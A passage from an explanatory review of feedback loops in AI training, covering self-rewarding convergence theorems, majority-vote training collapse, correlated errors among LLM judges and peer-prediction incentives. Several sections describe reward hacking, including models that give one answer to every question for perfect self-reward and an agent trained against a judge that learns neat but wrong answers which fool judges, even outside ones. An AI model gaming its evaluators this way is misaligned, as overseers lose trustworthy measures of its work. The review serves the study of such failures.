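π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(k·r_t(y)) / Z_t

Here k is a positive constant and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a fixed point the policy does not change, so exp(k·r(y)) must equal Z for every answer the agent still gives, which means all those answers have the same score. Dong and colleagues conclude that the process either keeps changing or stops where the reward no longer ranks the responses in the data.

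The condition applies only to answers that the agent still gives. An agent that always gives A satisfies it, since a single answer has a constant score, and the judge can still place A above B. An agent that always gives B or always gives C satisfies it too. The result is therefore compatible with a good outcome, but under this update rule, reaching a fixed point is no evidence about which answer the agent ends up giving.

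The conclusion also depends on reweighting the latest policy. Much of the theory of RLHF, including *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), instead penalizes distance from a reference model that stays fixed. The best policy for a judge r is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, λ is 0.05 and the judge is correct about all three. The agent gives B 99.75% of the time and A nearly all the rest. Another round leaves both models unchanged, so this is a fixed point, and the judge still ranks B above A and A above C. A constant reward is no longer necessary.

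The two rules also affect coverage differently. Suppose all three answers again start equally likely, k is 1, and the judge's mistaken scores stay fixed at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Reweighting the latest policy 20 times produces exactly the softmax agent with temperature 0.05, which gives B once in 400 answers. After 40 rounds, it gives B once in 163,000, and the chance keeps falling. With a fixed reference and λ = 0.05, the chance stays at one in 400 however many rounds pass.

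With unlimited labels and a judge able to express the truth, that would be enough to correct the mistake eventually. With limited labels it may not be enough, because the exponential delay proved by Xie and colleagues occurs with a fixed reference. Loops that carry over the previous agent, or periodically replace the reference with the latest agent, are closer to the case that Dong and colleagues analyse.

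### Users who leave and patients who go untreated

The judge can lack ratings from people who have left, as well as ratings of answers the agent does not give. Suppose half of a model's users rate it 0.9, the other half rate it 0.3, and the dissatisfied half leave. The average rating rises from 0.6 to 0.9 although the model has not changed. Exploring new answers does not help here, because the people who would have rated them differently are gone.

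Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated such departures while repeatedly training language models on their own outputs. In one task, the models continued news articles. The original data had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the researchers reduced the left-leaning share in each generation, as if left-leaning users were leaving. They tested the models on a balanced set of 1,000 articles. Over three generations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the share of continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning rose from 55.9% to 71.4%.

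Most of this increase came from training on the model's own writing rather than from users leaving. When Wang and colleagues removed left-leaning articles at the same rate but trained on real text, the share rose to only 59.8%. The researchers also programmed the departures, because they had no access to real user data. The experiment still illustrates the value of the balanced test set, since data from the remaining users would have under-represented the group that the model served worse.

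In another of their tasks, which used mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions narrowed over the generations while overall accuracy fell. A developer who tracked only the gap would have mistaken this decline for an improvement.

In medicine, a model's predictions can determine which outcomes anyone observes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients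 who would benefit most.

Suppose the two groups are equally large. Among patients with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. The new policy lowers overall survival from 60% to 50%. The usual measure of a model's discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with bad predictions now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a single yes-or-no patient feature, that the AUC stays the same or rises whenever a treatment helps everyone, doctors reserve it for patients with good predictions, and either everyone or no one received it before.

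A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed rates, would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast tumours and the hospital now observes 30%. But a policy that saved lives would also break the model's calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment has no effect.

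Retraining would make matters worse. A refitted model would predict 30% for fast-growing tumours, which is correct for untreated patients, and the hospital would keep withholding treatment. This is the A/B/C example again, with treating fast-growing tumours as B. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a remedy that also resembles exploration, a cluster-randomized trial in which randomly chosen doctors use the model, others do not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. The doctors without the model keep treating fast-growing tumours, so the trial provides outcomes that the hospital's own records would no longer contain.

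## When a model grades itself, what does a proof of convergence prove?

Once the agent gives an answer that the judge overrates, honest labels correct the rating. A model that grades its own answers lacks this correction, because its grades and its mistakes come from the same probabilities. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that such a loop still converges under certain conditions. But the theorem defines success as the model putting high probability on its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

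### What the theorem guarantees

In each round, the model answers n prompts twice. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is its log-probability under the current model, log π_t(y | x), so the more likely of two responses always gets the higher reward. Training raises the expected reward, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the current model. This reward is a simplified stand-in for the written grades in Self-Rewarding Language Models, where a less likely response can get a higher grade than a more likely one.

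The analysis tracks the policy condition number, κ_t, which is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same response to a given prompt, and it is large if the model spreads probability over many responses. κ_t also grows quickly with response length. If the most likely response to each prompt has 100 tokens, each with a 90% probability, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000, so κ_t is about 38,000.

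A prompt counts as a failure if the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most 1/2. The threshold comes from greedy decoding, which builds a response by taking the most likely token at each step. If a response has a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding always finds it. Otherwise, greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose the favourite has probability 0.4 and begins with "Yes", while three other responses have probability 0.2 each and begin with "No". Greedy decoding starts with "No" and never reaches the favourite.

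The paper has three main results, all of them up to constants and logarithmic factors.

- A single round can fail. On the hardest problems, the share of prompts that fail is at least √(κ_0 · log|Π| / n) for any self-rewarding algorithm, where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce.
- Repeated rounds contract the condition number: κ_T ≤ U + q^T (κ_0 − U), with q close to 1/(1 + √(nc)). Here U is the limiting value, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11.
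- After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than

(1 / (gδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where g is the favourite's smallest lead over the runner-up in log-probability. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so using four times as many samples roughly halves it.

Each round shrinks the term containing κ_0, and the paper gives this as the reason that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But further rounds can at most halve the bound. Because c also covers round 0, κ_0 cannot exceed 1/c, so the κ_0 term is never larger than the 1/√c beside it.

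The theorem also assumes that training can reach the ideal updated model. The paper derives the guarantee for linear softmax models and leaves full transformers, the networks behind current language models, as an open problem.

### The same guarantee for a wrong answer

With unlimited data, each round multiplies the latest policy by exp(r/λ) and rescales it, which is the update rule that Dong and colleagues analyse. Here r is log π_t, so exp(r/λ) equals π_t^(1/λ), and

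π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/λ) / Z

(λ appears as β in the paper's loss function and proof, but as 1/β in its first statement of the objective.) At λ = 1, each round squares the old probabilities and rescales them.

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.5 on a wrong answer, 0.4 on the right one and 0.1 on another wrong one.

| Round | Favourite (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer | κ |
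|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.381 | 0.024 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.290 | 0.001 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.856 | 0.144 | 0.000 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 1.03 |

After one round, the wrong answer has more than half the probability, so the prompt counts as a success. After four rounds, the wrong answer has 97%. If we swap the labels so that the favourite is the right answer, every number in the table and every quantity in the bound stays the same. In both cases, κ_0 is 2, c is 0.5 and g is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22.

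The theorem requires a weaker penalty than this, with λ at most about 1/√n. If n is 10,000 and λ is 0.01, the exponent is 101, and a single round leaves the right answer with a probability of about one in six billion.

The proof bounds how often the new model gives too little probability to the previous model's favourite answer, then uses the fact that the new model's own favourite must be at least as likely. Wherever this argument guarantees that the new model is confident, it is confident in the same answer as before. According to the paper, the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

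### When the favourite is likely to be right

Becoming more confident is useful if the model's favourite answers are mostly right. Suppose the model initially gives its favourite a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, and gives the right answer 0.4 whenever the favourite is wrong. If the favourite is right on 70% of prompts, the accuracy of a randomly drawn answer rises from 47% to 70% as the loop converges. If it is right on 30%, accuracy falls from 43% to 30%. Accuracy rises if more than about 44% of the favourites are right, so the loop can help even when slightly more than half are wrong.

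A model's most common answer tends to be right on problems that are fairly easy for it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The most common answer was right on 74.7% of 500 mathematics problems, but on only 68 of the 134 hardest.

The theorem concerns the most likely response, which may not give the most common final answer. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by ten derivations, each with probability 0.04, while one wrong response has probability 0.1. The right answer is then four times as common as the wrong one. But squaring the probabilities in each round favours the most likely response, so the right answer is only 1.6 times as common after one round and about a quarter as common after two.

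Rewarding a response's probability also favours short responses, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities, and each extra token lowers it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that responses became too short under such a reward. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all responses have the same length.

He and colleagues also tested a reward close to the theorem's, the average log-probability per token. They trained a small model on 25 math problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

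### Majority votes and reward errors

A majority-vote reward avoids the problem with multiple derivations. The model answers each prompt several times, and responses with the most common final answer get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. With λ = 1, an ideal round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7. The probability of the wrong answer in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.98 in four rounds.

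He and colleagues prove that this process converges geometrically to the initial majority answer. They assume that the majority answer never changes, so the theorem rules out correction from the start, although they also checked the assumption in experiments. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly shows that the probability of the favourite answer approaches 1, which leads to reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

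Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, also study a frequency reward, which gives each answer its share of the votes. In the example, the three answers earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Tan and colleagues measure bias in three ways:

- Reward noise is the average distance between the reward given and the true reward.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average distance between the reward given and the reward that the model's own votes would produce. It equals 1 when a model's votes are the only source of reward. With true labels in the example, it would be 0.1.
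- Symmetry bias starts from the reward wrongly withheld from right answers, divided by the reward wrongly given to wrong ones. It subtracts the ratio that would result if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers. A negative value means that the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

Majority voting has no reward noise when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, every response in the majority is rewarded by mistake, and every correct response wrongly gets no reward. The noise therefore equals the majority's share plus the correct answer's share, or 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in the example. The other 10% of responses correctly get a reward of 0.

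The frequency reward has a noise of 0.5 in the same case. But if the favourite were right, its noise would be 0.42, while the majority vote would have none. The frequency reward's advantage when the favourite is wrong also disappears as the model grows more confident. With the probabilities from round 4 of the table, the noise is 0.97 for the frequency reward and 1.00 for the majority vote.

### Why rewarding wrong answers does more harm

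To separate the three biases, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small open model, on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the true rewards. Random flips set the amount of noise, lopsided flips set its direction, and a further step tied the rewards to the model's current predictions.

More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. Tying the rewards to the model's predictions strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong. For a fixed amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

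This happens because the training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for its group, then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. In a group of four right responses and six wrong ones, the true rewards average 0.4, so right responses score +0.6 and wrong ones −0.4. If two of the right responses get no reward, the average falls to 0.2. Those two then score −0.2, the same as the wrong ones, while the other two score +0.8.

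If two wrong responses earn a reward instead, the average reward rises to 0.6 and those two responses each score +0.4, the same as the right ones. Both cases contain two errors, but only the second pushes the model towards wrong responses. When Tan and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding methods on the arithmetic data, errors accumulated and shifted towards this more harmful kind.

### Pooling votes from several models

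Their remedy replaces one model's votes with those of an ensemble. By default, two models each give eight responses to a problem, which keeps the total at the usual 16. The method averages the models' vote shares for each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. Each response then receives a blend of a hard reward (1 if it gives the chosen answer, 0 otherwise) and its answer's average vote share. The hard reward has more weight when the ensemble is more confident.

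Suppose a second model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the three answers in the example. Averaging these with the first model's probabilities gives 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, so the right answer now has the highest probability. If both models assigned the same probabilities, averaging would change nothing. The method therefore trains the models on different problems to keep them diverse, and merges them into one at the end.

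The selection also discards some of the responses that agree with a doubtful favourite. Even so, when the joint favourite was wrong, reward noise was 50.5% among the selected responses, compared with 65.5% without selection.

In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems and averaged its results over six benchmarks. The strongest existing self-rewarding method in the comparison was *Co-rewarding* (2025), which also votes on a rephrased version of each question.

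| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one right in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |

The ensemble beat Co-rewarding by 2.2 percentage points (6.2% relative) and came within 1.4 points (3.6% relative) of training on true labels.

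The last column fits the squaring example. Majority voting raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts fell by 7.7 points. A model that concentrates on its most likely answers stops giving less common ones, some of which were right. The ensemble reduced this loss without eliminating it.

### How long self-training improves before it fails

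Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on majority votes alone. At first, its accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as with true labels. On a set of 17,398 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems, and then collapsed while the reward the model gave itself jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

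In the theorems, the model settles on the answer it initially favoured for each prompt, and many of those answers are right. But a model that gives the same answer to every question also earns a perfect majority-vote reward, so the loop can stop at this worse outcome too.

Small training sets fit the theorems better. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only 30 problems, the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards the shortcut of a single answer. A smaller model trained by He and colleagues showed a similar divide. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking.

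On a larger set, He and colleagues tuned five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Stability depended heavily on the starting model. When the reward came from majority votes, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples remained stable throughout.

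*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under prolonged training. That model remained stable with majority votes on mathematics, but collapsed after about 200 steps when its reward was self-certainty, a measure of how sharply it favours particular next tokens.

Earlier failures have occurred in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for confidence, measured in four ways. The best version solved 16.6% of test problems at step 30, while a model trained on real program tests solved 15.4% at step 100. All four versions then levelled off or declined. Their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100. Confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart.

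The damage was sometimes hard to reverse. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps on real tests. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on real tests from scratch, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. For two of the other confidence measures, the late models scored nearly as high as the early ones.

Shafayat and colleagues found that a small amount of outside information can prevent the collapse. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so labels for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop. Training also stayed stable, with similar accuracy, when the labels were fixed majority votes from the untrained model. Fixed labels can't drift, but they keep the untrained model's mistakes.

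### How wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues offer the best argument that wrong majority votes need not do much harm. The squaring example treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt's own contribution to the update. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as wrong votes on other prompts.

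Researchers compared the updates from majority votes with those from true labels on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. The errors were specific to each prompt, so they largely cancelled across a batch, while the useful parts of the updates added up.

A further test changed the pattern of errors while keeping their number about the same. It measured the cosine between the corrupted and true updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong ones right reduced it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the cosine was −0.13. A judge that consistently favours short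 or long answers makes errors of this second kind, and a larger batch does not remove them.

Because prompts share parameters, self-training can also correct a model's most common answer when it is wrong, which the single-prompt theorems rule out. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps and then tested it on the 134 hardest problems, almost none of which appeared in its training data. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

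True labels still worked better. The share of the 500 test problems with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes, and to 84.5% after training on true labels. In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch for the majority-vote runs did not close the gap. The errors from successive steps also shared a slight common direction, so they accumulated somewhat faster than random errors would.

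## Does agreement among judges show that they are right?

Like any panel of judges, the ensemble that Tan and colleagues trained helps only if its members make different mistakes. If judges err independently, a developer can estimate how often they are wrong just from how often they disagree. But a unanimous panel may be no more reliable than one judge if its members make the same mistakes.

### When agreement bounds the error

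*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes a way to classify university web pages, for instance to find professors' home pages, with very few labelled examples. One classifier uses only the words on a page, the other uses only the words in links to that page, and each supplies training labels for the other. A link with the text "my advisor" probably points to a professor's page, so the words on that page become a training example for the first classifier. The analysis assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent given the true class. Among professors' pages, for example, the words on a page must carry no information about the words in links to it.

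In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester studied two classifiers that each use a different kind of evidence. They proved that if only the true class connects the two kinds of evidence, the rate at which the classifiers disagree limits their rate of error. Classifiers that usually agree must then both be tracking the class.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose two judges mark answers as right or wrong, with error rates e₁ and e₂ that are the same for right and wrong answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

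d = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁).

If two judges make errors independently and both error rates are below 50%, neither error rate can be higher than the rate at which they disagree. If the judges are equally good and disagree on 18% of answers, solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives an error rate of either 10% or 90%, because two judges that are nearly always wrong agree as often as two that are nearly always right. A few true labels can distinguish these cases, which unlabelled answers can't do.

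The full theorem allows more than two classes. If the first classifier disagrees on a share d of the items that the second puts in some class, then with enough data, the first's error rate on items that truly belong to that class is at most d/(1 − 2d), again up to a relabelling of the classes. With 10% disagreement, the error rate is at most 12.5%. The classifiers must also agree more often than not on every class. Two judges that accept everything fail this condition because, although they never disagree, they never reject anything.

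Both papers doubt the independence assumption. Blum and Mitchell thought it somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write the pages and the links to them. But they proved that it would let a learner turn a barely useful classifier into an accurate one without further labels, and took this as a sign that the assumption is too strong. Dasgupta and colleagues call it at best approximately true in practice. The assumption is even less plausible for AI judges, because they usually read the same answer, and its length, tone or layout can lead them all to the same verdict whether or not it is correct.

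### What shared errors cost

Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer that one judge accepts has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the judges err independently, they both accept 81% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones, so an answer that both accept has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they always give the same verdict, the chance stays at 25% because the second verdict adds no information.

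Real judges' verdicts fall between independent and identical. If two judges each accept a share p of wrong answers, and their verdicts on those answers have correlation ρ, both accept the same wrong answer with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, both accept 17.4% of wrong answers, nearly twice the 9% for independent judges.

For a larger panel, a standard summary is the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with ρ = 0.4 estimate an average as precisely as 2.1 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 in this example.

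### Paying judges to agree

Agreement is weaker evidence that judges are right if they have a reason to seek it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied peer prediction schemes, which reward people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. These schemes can make honest grading an equilibrium, but they always have other equilibria in which the grades do not depend on the essays' quality.

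Suppose half the essays are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. A student who reads an essay carefully gives the right grade 80% of the time but spends effort worth 0.1, while seeing its length takes no effort. Two students each earn 1 if their grades match. If both read carefully, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so each gains 0.58 on average after subtracting effort. If both grade by length, they always agree and each gains 1.

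Both patterns are equilibria. A student whose partner reads carefully would get only 0.5 by switching to grading by length, and a student whose partner grades by length would get only 0.4 by switching to careful reading.

Researchers have designed more elaborate payment schemes to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium. Gao and colleagues proved that no such scheme works in every setting if it uses only the graders' reports and no advance knowledge of how their information is distributed. Reports alone can show that graders agree, but not what they agree about. For every such scheme, there is a setting in which all graders do better by reporting an irrelevant signal that takes little effort to observe.

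Spot checks can give students a reason to grade essays carefully. Suppose a teaching assistant, who is always right, also grades a random share of the essays. Students earn 1 for each grade that matches the assistant's, and a flat payment for each essay the assistant doesn't check. Careful reading raises the chance of a match from 50% to 80%, so it is worth the effort if the assistant checks at least a third of the essays, whatever the other students do.

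If the scheme also rewards agreement on the unchecked essays, the assistant has to check more essays. In this example, it would have to check about 68% before students did better when they all read the essays than when they all graded by length. Gao and colleagues proved that, under natural conditions, adding any of the existing peer-prediction schemes they examined never reduces the number of checks needed.

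Training a judge to match other judges creates the same problem, because the judge can earn its reward by scoring answers on length as easily as by scoring them on quality. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on its own majority votes reached a similar equilibrium, giving almost the same answer to every question.

### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

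Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge model's answers instead of the true ones. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and underrated stronger models.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, though, at least one model had the right answer.

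Some of this overlap comes from the tests. Models that have nothing else in common can pick the same tempting wrong option, and answer keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. In some cases, the models agreed because the question was flawed.

Accurate models also agree more often because they are right more often. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this with a measure that is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. Across 130 models, the more capable ones still made mistakes that were more alike.

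Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. They caution that they have shown a correlation, not that similarity causes the higher scores.

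In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

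Some of the items are ambiguous, so the majority view isn't always clearly right. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two prompts, were much less accurate but also less correlated.

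| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing between responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok made more correlated errors, yet their vote was right 93.3% of the time. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted labels.

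### An agent that finds the shared mistakes

These studies tested models on fixed sets of questions, but in a training loop the agent's answers shift towards whatever the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how this shift affects both the judge in the loop and judges outside it.

The agent and judge were the same open model, Qwen3-4B, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The agent gave a final answer and a short trace of its working, with its usual reasoning switched off. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 training questions four times. The judge scored the answers without seeing the solutions, and DPO training made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones.

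Zhou then checked the agent's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the official solutions. The judge never saw this comparison. Zhou calls it a "hidden anchor", but it played no part in training, so it is an audit rather than an anchor in this reference's sense.

Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The difference between these shares, the judge–truth gap, was already 50.7 percentage points before training and grew to 73.5 points. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge kept accepting about 90% of answers and accuracy stayed flat.

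A control run used the same training algorithm but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap barely moved and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's scores caused the inflation. Length bias doesn't explain the inflation, because the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

The gap has two parts. Let a be the agent's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, and subtracting a gives

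gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a for any judge. With accuracy at 20.9%, the limit was 79.1 points, and the loop brought the gap within six points of it.

The limit is the most inflation possible, and inflation may not occur at all. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the agent was right 89.3% of the time, so the gap could have reached 10.7 points, but it was slightly negative.

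Zhou also gave the agent's answers to judges that had played no part in training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each accepted, in the run with the smallest effect:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

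The three-family panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers, and the average over three runs was 65%. If the judges had accepted wrong answers at the same individual rates but independently of one another, all three would have accepted 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Most of the 55% is therefore explained by how often each judge accepted wrong answers on its own. The agent had trained only against a Qwen judge, but the Llama and Gemma judges also came to accept more of its mistakes.

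The rise was modest for Llama, but that judge also became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its acceptance rate was 27 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones before training, and only 8 points higher afterwards.

When the agent was trained against the whole panel and earned a reward only if all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was outside the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

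### Why a different voting rule does not help

Suppose three judges are all more likely to accept wrong answers that look plausible. Half the wrong answers look implausible, and each judge accepts 10% of those. The other half look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those. Each judge therefore accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' decisions were independent across all wrong answers, all three would accept 12.5% of them. If their decisions are independent only within each half, all three accept (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5%. If the agent learns to make only plausible mistakes, all three accept 72.9% of them, and a majority vote accepts 97.2%.

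Zhou proved that under any monotone voting rule, a panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer can't fall as the answer becomes more plausible, and that it approaches 100% if every judge's chance does. A rule is monotone if changing one judge's vote from reject to accept can never make the panel reject an answer it would have accepted. The proof assumes that every judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises, and that nothing else links the judges' verdicts.

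Setting a stricter threshold or giving the better judges more weight doesn't change this. Kohli likewise found that, on fixed questions, established ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The one exception was an unstable method that helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

The argument fails if even one judge ignores plausibility. A program that recomputes the arithmetic would reject "17 × 6 = 112" however convincing the surrounding text was. If all judges must agree to accept an answer, that one rejection would block it.

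### Making the judge answer first

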